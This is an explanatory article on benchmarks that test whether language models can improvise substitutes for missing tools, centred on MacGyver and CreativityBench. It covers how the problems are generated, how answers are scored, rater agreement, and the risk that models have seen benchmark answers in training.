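# Improvised tool substitution benchmarks for language models

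## What do improvised tool substitution benchmarks test?

Improvised tool substitution benchmarks use written problems to test whether a language model can work out how to do an everyday job without the usual tool. A typical problem, from *MacGyver* (2023) by Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, describes someone who needs to roll out dough evenly but has no rolling pin. The person has a full bottle of wine, a silicone spatula, a clean cotton hand towel, a two-litre water jug and a wooden cutting board. The model reads this as plain text and has to write a solution, which in this case is expected to be using the wine bottle as a rolling pin.

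To get there, the model has to treat a container for drink as a roller, a use nobody designed it for. It also has to keep to the list: an answer that fetches a length of pipe from the garage solves some other problem. And the fix has to work on actual dough. The towel is too soft to flatten anything, and the cutting board would flatten the dough but hardly evenly. (The water jug is a closer call. It depends on the jug's shape, which the problem leaves out.)

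Many problems add conditions that rule out the most obvious substitute. In another problem from the same set, a person building a snowman has lost their gloves. They have thick wool socks that could serve as mittens, but the socks are damp and would make their hands colder. An answer that uses the socks as mittens fails, even though this is an unusual use for them.

MacGyver contains 1,683 problems that GPT-4 drafted and people checked. The model answers in free text, giving the steps of a solution or, for the 377 problems that have no safe and reasonable one, explaining why the goal can't be reached. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), the second main benchmark, has about 14,000 tasks generated from a database that links the parts of some 4,000 objects to their physical attributes and the actions those attributes allow. The model has to pick both the right object and the right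 part of it, which makes it harder to score well with a plausible guess.

### Affordances and functional fixedness

Both benchmarks rely on the concept of an affordance, an action that an object's shape, material or condition makes possible. The perceptual psychologist J. J. Gibson, who introduced the concept in 1979, used it to mean the actions that an environment makes possible for a particular animal. *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (Glenberg and Robertson, 2000) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant, and affords protection from a snarling dog only to someone strong enough to lift it.

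The benchmarks leave out most of this. They assume an ordinary human body and treat affordances as facts about objects. Qian and colleagues, for example, attribute a key's affordance for prying open a sealed box to its rigid, sharp tip. This simplification matters little for dough and boxes, but it would matter more where someone's strength or reach determines whether the fix works.

An object has many more affordances than normal uses. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* points out that people can scrunch a sandwich wrapper into a ball for a game of hoops or cover their hair with it. Functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in its usual role and so miss its other possible uses.

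The classic demonstration is the candle problem, devised by the Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker and made available in English in his monograph *On problem-solving* (1945). The participant has to fix a candle to a wall so that the wax won't drip onto the table, using only a box of tacks and a book of matches. The neat solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. Many people take a long time to see this or never do, and try to tack the candle itself to the wall or glue it there with melted wax.

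*Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (2000) summarizes Duncker's finding that people do better on the task when the box arrives empty than when it arrives full of tacks. The objects and what participants know about them are the same in both versions, and the only difference is whether the box is already holding something. So people who fail with the full box seem to know what boxes can support but don't use that knowledge. In a similar task, children of six and seven also show the effect, while five-year-olds don't, which fits the idea that fixedness comes from learning what things are for.

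Every wrong answer from a language model is ambiguous in the same way. A score can't show whether the model lacks the information that wine bottles roll, or has it but didn't use it.

Wording also matters a good deal in text versions of the test. The instructions that Tian and colleagues gave their human raters contain the candle problem twice, once with "a box of thumbtacks" and once with a sturdy open paper box and the tacks as separate items. The second version is close to Duncker's empty box because it presents the box as a separate object, which gives the solver half the discovery. Any list of objects probably helps the solver a little in this way, since it singles out things that would be part of the background in a real kitchen.

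### How the task differs from thinking up uses for a brick

Psychologists often divide creative thought into divergent thinking, which produces many possible uses or ideas, and convergent thinking, which narrows them to one that meets the goal. Tian and colleagues take this distinction from the psychologist J. P. Guilford's writing in the 1960s, and they consider both kinds of thinking necessary for their problems. In the dough example, divergent thinking produces possible uses for a wine bottle, such as propping a door open, weighing down a tablecloth, or rolling. Convergent thinking settles on rolling, after checking that glass is hard enough and that the side of the bottle is reasonably straight.

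Tests of alternative uses mostly measure the first half. They name an object, such as a brick, and ask for as many uses as the person can think of. Scoring typically counts the answers and the different kinds of answer, and gives credit for rare ones. Researchers have also given such tests to language models. Tian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Koivisto and Grassini that used a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Qian and colleagues accept that current models can score well on adapted creativity tests, but object that the scores are sensitive to the prompt and that the grading is expensive or noisy.

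A more basic difference is that a substitution problem supplies a goal and a closed list of objects, so an answer can be wrong. Few answers are wrong when the task is to list uses. "Anchor a boat with it" is a decent use for a brick whether or not anyone has a boat, a rope, or a brick heavy enough to hold the boat.

Originality matters much less in these benchmarks than on a test that rewards rare ideas. Plenty of home bakers know the wine-bottle trick, so it would score low on such a test, but here it is a complete answer. MacGyver's raters check for unconventional use, meaning the use of an object for a purpose it was not designed for, which is a lower bar than novelty. Qian and colleagues describe creative intelligence as producing solutions that are both novel and useful under constraints. Usefulness is fairly easy to recognise in these problems, but novelty is harder to establish because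 a model trained on a large share of the internet may well have read about the bottle.

### Earlier tests in text

Two decades earlier, Glenberg and Robertson also wanted uses that their human readers were unlikely to have met before. They wrote 18 short scenarios with three endings each. In one, Marissa has forgotten to bring a pillow on a camping trip and makes a substitute by filling an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes. In another, Mike has to protect his face from a freezing wind and buys a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. Twenty-four psychology students rated every ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

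The experiment tested latent semantic analysis (LSA), a 1990s method that represents each word by 300 to 400 numbers derived from the texts in which the word occurs. The cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers measures how related the words are, with values near 0 for words that hardly share contexts. Glenberg and Robertson chose their endings so that the workable and unworkable substitutes would have similar LSA scores. The table gives the average results, and its ratings come from the students who judged sensibility first.

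| Ending | Example for the pillow | Mean rating (1 to 7) | LSA cosine between the key words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related object, workable | sweater filled with clothes | 6.10 | 0.25 |
| Unusual object, workable | sweater filled with leaves | 4.32 | 0.06 |
| Unusual object, unworkable | sweater filled with water | 1.31 | 0.06 |

People easily told leaves from water, but LSA couldn't. Glenberg and Robertson concluded that statistics about words cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of a new situation, and that readers instead work out what the objects would allow a body to do. They also considered whether people just know that leaves can stuff a pillow. They replied that they had rarely or never come across these uses themselves, and that the low cosines show that the two words seldom share a context in print. This is decent evidence against memorised word pairs, but weaker evidence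 against more general knowledge, such as that soft, dry things make good stuffing.

The paper attributes the middling 4.32 to differences between people. A light sleeper may doubt a pillow that crackles, and anyone who has watched a newspaper tear in the wind may doubt that it would work as a scarf. Whether a substitute works is often a matter of degree, so a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong has to set a cutoff.

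In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) gave the same 18 scenarios to the neural language models BERT, RoBERTa and the far larger GPT-3. Their main measure was surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to a word in its position, so halving p adds 1 to the surprisal. In one scenario, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. A model that has learned what these objects can be used for should assign higher surprisal to "glasses" than to "shirt".

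BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between workable and unworkable objects. GPT-3 did, which counts against the strong claim that word statistics can't carry any such information. But GPT-3 matched people only loosely. The researchers collected new ratings, keeping data from 123 participants, and whether the object would work explained 34% of the variance in those ratings, compared with 13% for the best GPT-3 measure. People also preferred the towel to the shirt, a distinction that didn't show up in GPT-3's surprisal.

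Jones and colleagues used only eighteen scenarios, and surprisal is an indirect measure because they didn't ask GPT-3 directly whether glasses can dry feet. They leave open whether bigger models would close the gap or whether models need something closer to bodily experience. Arthur Glenberg leans towards bodily experience. The workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) gives his hypothesis that people understand many affordances by simulating the scene in terms of sensation and movement, as when they judge that a map will fan flames and a rock won't.

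GPT-4, released in 2023, still made mistakes on strange enough cases. According to The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, it preferred a cup with the bottom cut off to a lightbulb with the bottom cut off for holding water. The cup would leak immediately, but the bulb could be turned over and used as a small glass bowl. A single example chosen to make a model fail doesn't show how often it fails, which is one reason to want a benchmark with a thousand problems.

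In the scenario experiments, the researchers supplied the substitute and the reader or model only had to react to it, which is a different task from finding one. Tian and colleagues consider PIQA, a 2020 benchmark of physical common sense with questions about everyday goals and their solutions, the earlier test most similar to their own. In their view, their benchmark adds an emphasis on using objects unconventionally, ruling out objects that don't help, and combining several objects to reach one goal.

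Robotics had a version of the full task before that. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) takes its name from the 1980s television series about a secret agent who gets out of trouble with paper clips and rubber bands. It defines a MacGyver problem as one whose goal state the agent can't reach using what it currently knows, but could reach if it knew everything its sensors and limbs allow.

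Their practical example is a loose screw and a missing screwdriver. The agent knows about pliers, a hammer, a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape, but only the pliers and hammer count as tools. It can only select a tool designed for the fastener in question, so no plan can include the coin, however long the agent searches. This is a literal case of functional fixedness. Before planning can help, the agent has to explore or observe until it learns that a coin can turn a screw.

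Sarathy and Scheutz also prove that recognising a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete in the general case, which means that the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A stuck agent often has no practical way to tell whether it has missed a solution or none exists. The unsolvable problems in MacGyver put a language model in a small version of this position, with half a dozen objects. The text benchmarks leave out the last step of the robotic test, in which the robot has to carry out its plan and turn the screw.

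## How are the problems built so that the usual tool is missing?

Removing the usual tool takes one sentence, such as "you don't have a rolling pin". It is harder to choose the remaining objects so that a fix exists but isn't the first thing anyone would try, and to do that more than a thousand times without reusing the same few tricks. MacGyver starts from an easy situation and makes it harder, while CreativityBench starts from an answer and builds a situation in which it is the best one available.

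### Making an easy problem harder

Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the MacGyver problems because people would have taken a long time to write thousands of them. To keep GPT-4 from reusing the same settings, they added more than 50 handwritten tags for places and activities to its prompt, such as hotel rooms, dog training and desert survival. They asked for 15 problems at a time, which produced more variety than asking for one. They then used a model that compares the meanings of sentences to filter out new problems that were too similar to earlier ones.

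GPT-4 revised each draft twice. It first ruled out the earlier, most direct solution by adding properties to the objects, such as a size or a material. It then gave the solver more options to consider by adding distractors, which are objects that the intended solution probably doesn't need.

The three versions of the snowman problem below show how this works. They are reconstructed from the problem's finished wording, so GPT-4's drafts may have looked different.

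1. You are building a snowman and have lost your gloves. You have a pair of thick wool socks, a litre of just-boiled water, a thermos and a snow scoop. The obvious fix is to wear the socks as mittens.
2. The socks are now damp from sweat and snow, and would make your hands colder. You could shape the snow with the scoop instead, so that your hands hardly touch it.
3. A hairbrush, a small shovel and the lid of a plastic container join the list. The scoop still works, but there are three more objects to think about.

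Version 2 is harder than version 1 but arguably less inventive, because moving snow with a snow scoop is a more conventional use than wearing socks on your hands. A revision that rules out the obvious substitute can leave an ordinary solution. The distractors may not all be useless either, since the lid would make a decent scraper for smoothing the snowman.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the revisions made the problems harder by giving GPT-4 all three versions of 200 problems and having people grade its answers.

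| Version | Feasible and efficient | Feasible but inefficient | Infeasible | GPT-4 called the problem unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First draft | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.0% | 0.1% |
| 2. Properties added | 34.7% | 32.2% | 31.7% | 1.4% |
| 3. Distractors added | 25.4% | 37.9% | 35.7% | 1.0% |

The two revisions seem to have hurt GPT-4 in different ways. After the added properties, infeasible answers rose by 7.7 percentage points. After the distractors, they rose by only 4.0 points, while efficient answers fell by 9.3 and inefficient ones rose by 5.7. The distractors may mostly have led GPT-4 to less efficient solutions, perhaps because it tried to use every item on the list. This interpretation is tentative, because 4 points is only eight of the 200 problems. The overall fall in efficient answers is about 27 problems, which is harder to attribute to chance.

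The researchers conclude that the finished problems are more difficult and require more creativity. The table supports the claim about difficulty, at least for GPT-4, but a problem can also get harder because it has more details to keep track of.

After the revisions, three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read each problem and judged whether it was solvable and, if so, whether an efficient solution needed an unconventional use. The researchers threw out a further 7% of problems as ambiguous or contradictory. In one ambiguous problem, a few keys on a keyboard have stopped working. The listed objects include sticky notes that have lost their stickiness and a paperclip that is too stiff, but the text includes no explanation of what is wrong with the keys, so nobody can tell what would count as a repair.

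That left 1,683 problems in the published set, of which 1,306 are solvable and 377 are not. Of the solvable problems, 1,073 require using an object in an unconventional way, and 233 can be solved efficiently with every object in its normal role. So about 64% of the benchmark tests improvisation in the strict sense. The unsolvable problems presumably come largely from the added properties, which sometimes rule out the only solution. They are worth keeping because without them a model could safely assume that every problem has an answer.

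The set contains about 3,800 different tools, although this counts a plastic knife and a metal knife separately. The most common affordances are holding and covering things, followed by tying or connecting, and cleaning.

GPT-4 also proposed a solution to every problem, which became the reference solution only if all three crowdworkers accepted it as valid. Otherwise a person wrote the reference solution or, if the problem was unsolvable, explained why the goal couldn't be reached. Requiring all three to agree is a fairly strict check against solutions that don't work. It is a weaker check against inefficient ones, because a valid solution only has to be feasible, so the reference solution isn't always the best one. Tian and colleagues also published additional human-written solutions to the solvable problems, so evaluators can compare an answer against more than one solution.

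### Starting from a database of uses

When a model fails a MacGyver problem, the dataset doesn't show which property of which object the model should have noticed. Qian and colleagues object that MacGyver isn't explicitly built around affordances, and that scoring it often relies on another language model's judgement. For CreativityBench, they therefore had GPT-5.2 write a database of objects and their possible uses, then generate problems from it.

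Their instructions to GPT-5.2 use a pair of reading glasses as an example. GPT-5.2 splits the object into at most eight parts that don't overlap and together make up the whole: the front frame, lenses, hinges, arms and tips. It then lists each part's attributes. Physical attributes, such as shape, material, rigidity and weight, stay fixed, while state attributes, such as temperature, dampness and whether the part is hidden, can change. From these attributes GPT-5.2 works out what someone could do with the part. In symbols, the chain is:

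e → P(e) → A(p) → F(p)

Here e is an object, P(e) is its set of parts, A(p) is the set of attributes of one part p, and F(p) is the set of affordances that those attributes give it. Each affordance f is an action a together with three conditions:

f = (a, Cᵤ, Cₑ, Cᵣ)

The use condition Cᵤ is whatever someone has to do to the part first. The environment condition Cₑ is what the surroundings have to supply, and the recipient condition Cᵣ describes the thing the part will act on. For example, a glass lens can cut small items if someone breaks it first (the use condition) and the material is fairly thin and no harder than glass (the recipient condition). Cutting has no environment condition, but focusing light through the same lens would need a light source.

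Every affordance also gets a typicality level. Level 0 is the part's normal function, and levels 1 to 5 are what Qian and colleagues call emergency uses. A level 5 use is easy, effective and natural. People might try a level 3 use a few times in real emergencies, but they would hardly ever try a level 1 use unless nothing else was available. Cutting with a broken lens is level 2 because it's dangerous and ruins the glasses.

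GPT-5.2 had to write exactly six affordances for each part, one per level from 0 to 5. The database has 26,238 parts and 157,427 affordances, one fewer than six per part would give. This quota means that every part is given a "highly suitable" alternative use, even if it has no good one, as is probably true of a hinge pin. The levels are therefore good for ranking the uses of one part, but less reliable for comparing different parts, such as a level 5 use of a hinge with a level 5 use of a towel.

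The database's 3,816 objects include many versions of the same thing. GPT-5.2 covered eight household scenes (kitchen, living room, dining room, bedroom, bathroom, garage, garden and home office), with 50 objects sampled for each. That makes about 400 ordinary objects, with nine or ten versions of each on average. The versions differ in their attributes, which can change their uses considerably. For example, an empty, dry vacuum bag can store other objects, while a full one can serve as a temporary cushion.

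### Building a task around a broken lens

A CreativityBench task has three components:

T = (S, E, g), where g = (e, p, f)

S is the written scenario, E is the set of objects in the scene, and g is the stored answer, a triple of an object, one of its parts and an affordance of that part. GPT-5.2 starts with g. The lens comes from the instructions, but the rest of the example in this subsection is hypothetical.

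Before picking affordances, Qian and colleagues grouped those in each scene by meaning. Picking at random would have produced many near-copies, since dozens of household objects can cut something. They turned each description into a list of numbers with an OpenAI embedding model, then merged the descriptions step by step into clusters. They used complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their two least similar members, and capped how far apart the members of a cluster could be. This gave 3,200 to 3,700 clusters per scene, with an average of five or six affordances in each.

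They then drew stored answers from small, medium and large clusters and from every typicality level. A large cluster is supposed to indicate a common use, which is reasonable, but the database has many versions of each object. An unusual use could end up in a large cluster just because the database describes the same toothbrush twenty times.

Suppose the draw gives "reading glasses, lens, cut small items". GPT-5.2 has to choose something for the lens to cut and invent a person who needs it cut, without naming the glasses or hinting at the mechanism. The instructions contrast a good problem with a bad one for another affordance, applying a little moisture to a surface. The good problem describes someone who has a small stain on a jacket and no wet cloth nearby, while the bad one asks how to put a damp spot on an absorbent surface, which practically gives the mechanism away. For the lens, a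 good problem might describe someone who needs to open a taped parcel at home but left the scissors at the office.

Two checks then test whether a better answer exists. In the first, GPT-5.2 compares the lens with the other parts of the same glasses. If the front frame is thin steel, its edge might slit the tape without breaking anything, and GPT-5.2 would have to reject the lens and draw another stored answer. If the frame is smooth plastic, the lens could pass.

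In the second check, GPT-5.2 compares the lens with every part of up to 30 other objects. The comparison covers how easy each part is to reach, what damage its use would do, how willing people would be to use it, how common the use is, and how safe. If another object would do the job better, or if it's unclear which is better, GPT-5.2 keeps the lens as the answer and leaves the other object out of the scene. A door key is clearly a better way to open a parcel than a broken lens, so the room can't contain one. It shouldn't contain a pen or a metal ruler either, which makes it unusual for a home office.

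The remaining objects can serve as distractors. A spare light bulb could also supply a sharp edge if someone broke it, but its thin curved glass would be more dangerous to handle. It would count as a similar distractor, meaning one that could do the job but less well. A cushion would count as dissimilar because it can't cut anything. Each task has 3, 6, 9 or 12 distractors, which are all similar, all dissimilar or half of each. (The effect on scores turns out to be rather surprising, and a later section covers it.)

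Finally, GPT-5.2 adds the parcel and a few background props, describes the room in the first person, and writes the stored solution. The solution has four entries: how to prepare the parcel, how to prepare the lens, what the surroundings need, and how to cut the tape.

The tested model sees the problem and a full description of every object. It must name an object and a part, and give instructions for using it. Much of the task is reading, because an object in the database has about 108 attributes on average, so a scene with 12 distractors contains roughly 1,400. MacGyver's dough problem, by contrast, doesn't even give the shape of the water jug.

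The finished benchmark has 14,280 tasks but probably far fewer different answers. The settings give two tasks for each combination of distractor type and number, or up to 24 tasks for each stored answer. If every answer were used in all 24, there would be exactly 595 answers, and many tasks would differ only in the objects around the answer. Some tasks also don't involve repurposing, because Qian and colleagues include level 0 when they draw tasks. They describe the set as roughly balanced across levels, so the answer is a part doing its normal job in perhaps one task in six.

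### One stored answer against many possible ones

A MacGyver solver can propose any solution that works with the listed objects. If someone rolls the dough with the water jug and the jug is a smooth cylinder, a sensible judge will accept it even though the reference solution uses the wine bottle. Because of this freedom, a person has to judge every answer, which is slow and expensive.

A program can calculate CreativityBench's two main measures by comparing names. The object score is the share of tasks in which the model picks the stored object, and the part score is the share in which it picks both the stored object and the stored part. Only the written instructions for using the part need a judge.

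The drawback is that a workable answer can count as wrong. This isn't rare, because the scenes include similar distractors that were chosen because GPT-5.2 judged they could do the job, only less well. A model that opens the parcel with the light bulb scores zero on both measures, even though it has solved the person's problem, at some risk of injury. CreativityBench scores whether a model picks the best object, but most people in an emergency would settle for one that works.

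The part score is even stricter because it depends on where GPT-5.2 drew the boundaries between parts. Someone who picks the right object and describes the right action can still lose the point by naming a neighbouring part.

This format also excludes answers that combine objects, because GPT-5.2 had to write affordances that one part could provide alone. The standard solution to the candle problem, for example, needs both the tacks and the box, so it wouldn't fit into a single triple. MacGyver allows such combinations, which are a large part of what people mean by improvising.

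Qian and colleagues reply that they don't claim every real problem has a single valid solution. They chose one stored answer per task to compare models rigorously, and they built the two checks to make sure that answer was well supported. This is a fair defence of comparisons between models if all the models lose about the same share of points on good alternatives, but it doesn't help much with the absolute scores. A part score of 20% would not mean that the model fails to find a working fix 80% of the time.

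It is hard to tell from the paper how often the stored answer is the best one. Ten annotators with a background in science or engineering first solved a sample of 100 tasks, then compared their answers with the stored ones and read the reasons given in the database for preferring the stored ones. On average, they rated the stored answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness. This is only moderately positive, especially since the annotators had just read the arguments for those answers.

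An automatic comparison gave the benchmark a much better result, but it can't count as an independent check. When a model had picked the wrong object or part, a judge from Google's Gemini family preferred the stored answer more than 95% of the time. The judge had also been given GPT-5.2's verdict from the construction stage on why the stored answer was better, and was told to take it into account. The 95% therefore mostly measures how often the judge agreed with GPT-5.2's reasoning.

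### What follows from having models write the problems

MacGyver tested GPT-4 on problems that GPT-4 had written, and CreativityBench did the same with GPT-5.2. Each model may have had an advantage, because the problems relied on uses for objects that the model itself had generated.

In MacGyver, GPT-4's role in building the problems could lower its score as easily as raise it. The first revision rules out a solution from GPT-4's own draft, but a person or another model might have started with a different idea that the revision would still allow. GPT-4 also supplied part of the answer key, but this matters little when people grade each answer on whether it works.

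GPT-5.2 had a larger role in CreativityBench, since it selected the parts, attributes and affordances, wrote the problems, and picked the best answers. But some smaller models matched the stored answers more often than it did, which suggests that creating the benchmark didn't give it a large advantage. Physical errors are a more serious concern. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a plastic arm as stiff enough to pry open a tin, the arm becomes the stored answer, and a model that correctly rejects it loses the point.

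Three crowdworkers read every MacGyver problem, whereas Qian and colleagues refined the CreativityBench prompts by hand and then checked samples of 0.1%. Human reviewers passed about 95% of the database sample and 98% of the task-stage sample. The 98% figure is a little puzzling, because 0.1% of 14,280 tasks is about 14, and no number of passes out of 14 comes to 98%. It may count individual judgements or intermediate outputs instead of whole tasks.

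The database has an error rate of about 5%, and a single task draws on hundreds of attributes, so most scenes probably contain a mistake. It usually won't matter unless it concerns the stored answer or one of its close competitors. The researchers argue that the benchmark is more systematic and easier to audit than freely written problems because GPT-5.2 only filled in a scheme that they had defined. The scheme does make errors easier to find, since anyone can look up why the database ranks the lens above the other objects, but someone still has to check the entries.

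Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their problems may reflect North American and European settings because GPT-4, which wrote them, trained mostly on English text. The people who graded the answers were in the United States, and the tags include university campuses, dog training and school science fairs. Common objects include yoga mats, frisbees and hairdryers, and the dough problem is set in a household that keeps wine.

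CreativityBench seems likely to share this slant, although the paper doesn't discuss it in those terms. A home with a garage, a garden, a dining room and a home office is fairly prosperous. Qian and colleagues defend the focus on households as a way to control the objects and distractors more carefully, and it does serve that purpose. The slant matters less for ranking models on the same problems than for comparing models with people. Someone who has never owned a pool noodle may fail a problem for reasons unrelated to creativity, but may know excellent repairs for objects that neither benchmark includes.

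### Could models have seen the answers?

Both benchmarks are public, so later models may have trained on them. Tian and colleagues' repository contains the MacGyver problems and reference solutions as spreadsheets, along with about 4,700 further answers and their human grades. Qian and colleagues also released their data and code. A model that has memorised a reference solution could repeat it without reasoning about the objects.

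Timing limits the risk for the first published scores. The 2023 models were tested on MacGyver before the set was widely available, and GPT-5.2 can't have trained on problems it wrote after its training. The risk is greater for any model trained since. GPT-4.1-mini, which Qian and colleagues tested on 100 MacGyver problems, came out in 2025, well after the reference solutions went online. If CreativityBench does reuse a few hundred stored answers across its 14,280 tasks, memorising one version of a task would also help with the other versions.

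Neither paper reports a test for this kind of exposure, so we can't tell from their results how much memory contributes. One test would be to give a model the first half of a MacGyver problem and see whether it can reproduce the second half word for word. Another would be to generate new problems, which is feasible because both teams published their pipeline code. If a model did much better on the published problems than on new ones of similar difficulty, it would probably have seen the published ones.

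## How do human raters decide whether an improvised fix would work?

Tian and colleagues paid raters to judge MacGyver's answers using written definitions and a few graded examples. The raters did not have the physical objects, such as dough, a candle or snow, in front of them.

### What the raters had to judge

Raters could call a problem solvable only if someone could safely and reasonably reach the goal with the listed objects. Tian and colleagues illustrated the safety condition with a problem about takeaway food going cold at a food truck park. The list has a car engine, thin foil that tears easily, a rock, a can of soda and a cloth bag. Only the engine gives off heat, and cooking food on it isn't safe, so the correct answer is "unsolvable".

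Whether to warm a burrito on a hot engine is a question of risk more than of physics. The engine can heat it, and some drivers do cook foil-wrapped food that way on long trips. "Unsolvable" therefore covers both goals that nobody could reach and goals that a sensible person wouldn't pursue with those objects. The instructions don't define "safe" or "reasonable" any further, so raters had to decide for themselves what counted. Some problems leave them less to decide. One about reheating pizza in a hotel room includes the rule that the iron must not touch the pizza directly, and a participant got round it by wrapping the pizza in foil before ironing it.

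Raters judge a solution feasible if the approach solves the stated problem and every step can be done with the listed objects. They judge a feasible solution efficient if it has no redundant steps and the problem probably can't be solved in fewer.

A rater can judge whether a solution is feasible just by thinking through the steps on the screen. Judging its efficiency is much harder because the rater has to compare it with solutions that nobody has written down. Counting steps can also mislead, since holding a candle against a wall until the wax sets is one step but probably more trouble than pushing in four tacks.

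An object's intended purpose alone determines whether a use counts as unconventional. Reaching a high place with a broomstick is unconventional because brooms are made for sweeping. Sticking a balloon to a corkboard with superglue is conventional, although few people have ever done it, because glue is made for joining things.

Originality needs a separate rating. For *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), annotators ranked 30 MacGyver solutions by how inventively each used the objects, with instructions to ignore feasibility and safety. The guidelines' example of a top-tier idea is polishing scratched glasses with toothbrush bristles spun in a drill, which is inventive but might well add scratches.

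MacGyver's first rating form sensibly had raters decide whether the problem was solvable before they saw a proposed answer, which made it harder for a confident but wrong answer to sway them. They could change their decision afterwards. This helps when the answer contains a good idea they had missed, but it also means a persuasive bad answer could still mislead them.

### Three answers to the candle problem

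The instructions include three graded answers to the version of Duncker's candle problem that lists the open paper box and the tacks separately.

The efficient answer is the standard one, which is to tack the box to the wall and stand the candle on it. It earns the top grade because the box both holds up the candle and catches the wax.

In the inefficient answer, the solver lights the candle, uses melted wax to glue it directly to the wall, holds it in place until the wax cools, and puts the box on the desk below to catch the drips. Tian and colleagues count this as feasible because the candle ends up on the wall and the desk stays clean. It doesn't get the top grade because the other answer is simpler.

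The infeasible answer is to tack the candle to the wall and put the box on the desk with its base facing the solver. Either of two faults would be enough to make this fail. It isn't clear how thumbtacks could hold a candle tightly against a wall, and a box lying on its side won't collect wax.

The grade for the wax answer is debatable. Intropsych's *problem solving*, a page from an online psychology textbook, includes dripping wax onto the wall among the typical ideas that won't work. Either verdict could be right, depending on the candle and the wall. A birthday candle might stick to rough plaster, while a heavy dinner candle might slide off gloss paint, and the problem doesn't specify the candle's weight or the wall's surface. The efficient answer is also debatable, because it leaves a lit candle burning down towards a paper box. A rater who took the car-engine example seriously might reasonably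 object to that.

### Six grades for the benchmark

To compare people with models on 323 of the problems, Tian and colleagues gave raters a finer set of grades and asked them to justify each choice briefly.

| Grade | What the answer does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a feasible and efficient solution | Correct |
| B | Gives a feasible but less efficient solution | Correct |
| C | Recognises an unsolvable problem and gives the right justification | Correct |
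| D | Is partly wrong, for example with one or two infeasible steps | Wrong |
| E | Is mostly or entirely wrong | Wrong |
| F | Gets the problem's solvability wrong | Wrong |

The total score is the share of answers graded A, B or C. An answer with four good steps and one impossible step gets a D, and complete nonsense gets an E. Neither counts toward the total, but the separate grades distinguish them.

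The six grades in the table have no obvious place for an answer that is correct for the wrong reason, such as one that rightly calls the takeaway problem unsolvable but says this is because the can of soda is too cold. The first rating form had a separate option for such answers. Without it, a rater would presumably choose D or E.

An F can also penalise ingenuity, because raters who believe a problem is unsolvable give an F to any solution, even one that would work.

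### How often the raters agreed

Tian and colleagues used qualifying tasks to select 160 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them more than $18 an hour. Three of them graded each answer. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters gave the same label, and pₑ is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates.

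Suppose two raters each call 80 out of 100 problems solvable. They agree on 90 problems, calling 75 solvable and 15 unsolvable, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.90. By chance alone, both would say "solvable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "unsolvable" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the expected agreement, pₑ, is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A rater who called every problem solvable would agree with either of them on 80 problems, but would have a kappa of 0 because chance alone would produce that much agreement.

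The average kappas for MacGyver were 0.67 for solvability, 0.77 for whether an efficient solution needs an unconventional use, and 0.71 for the grades given to answers. If raters used each label about as often as it appears in the final data, we estimate that two raters would have agreed on solvability for about 89% of problems and on unconventional use for about 93%. They would have given the same grade, out of six, to about 78% of GPT-4's answers.

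Some of those disagreements matter much more than others. If one rater chooses A and the other B, the answer is correct either way, but if they choose B and D, whether it counts at all depends on which rating is used. The 0.71 figure combines both kinds of disagreement.

Kappa also can't detect mistakes that raters share. They all read the same instructions, which include the wax answer as an example of a feasible solution. If that example is wrong, it could have increased their agreement while making their grades less accurate.

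### Why one low grade can outweigh two high ones

The raters disagreed more often about whether a solution was efficient than about other things. Tian and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in individual raters' knowledge, because a rater who hasn't thought of the best solution may give a weaker one full marks.

A majority vote can overrule the only rater who has seen a better solution. In the pizza problem, the hotel room has an iron, a kettle, foil, a hairdryer and a few other things. GPT-4 suggested boiling water, wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with the steam. Two raters might find this perfectly efficient, while a third realises that you could just iron the foil parcel and grades the steam method inefficient.

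Tian and colleagues therefore replaced the majority vote with the worse label for solvable problems and kept the majority vote for everything else. The table compares the two methods on hypothetical sets of grades.

| Three raters' grades | Majority grade | Worse-label grade | Does the total score change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | A | B | No, both grades count as correct |
| B, D, B | B | D | Yes, from correct to wrong |

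MacGyver's efficiency figures depend heavily on this choice. If ten answers all received the first set of grades, the share of efficient answers would fall from 100% to 0%, while the share of correct answers would stay at 100%.

The rule makes sense for judging efficiency because the raters' opinions aren't equally informative. A rater who knows a shorter solution can prove that it exists by describing it, while the other two have only failed to think of one.

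The worse-label rule is harder to defend for feasibility. Tian and colleagues' only example is about efficiency, but their wording covers every grade on a solvable problem, including the second row of the table. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a fix that works. A majority vote would reject it less than 1% of the time, but the worse-label rule would do so about 14% of the time. However, the rule also catches more real faults. If each rater has a 20% chance of missing a fault, a majority vote would miss it about 10% of the time and the worse-label rule less than 1%.

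The choice depends on whether raters more often accept faulty fixes or reject sound ones. They probably miss many faults, since a fluent list of steps is easy to accept. But they can also reject a sound fix because it relies on something they don't know. One MacGyver problem asks how to get aphids off some flowers without pesticide, and GPT-4 proposed soaking crushed garlic in water. A rater who knows nothing about gardening has little basis for judging whether that would work.

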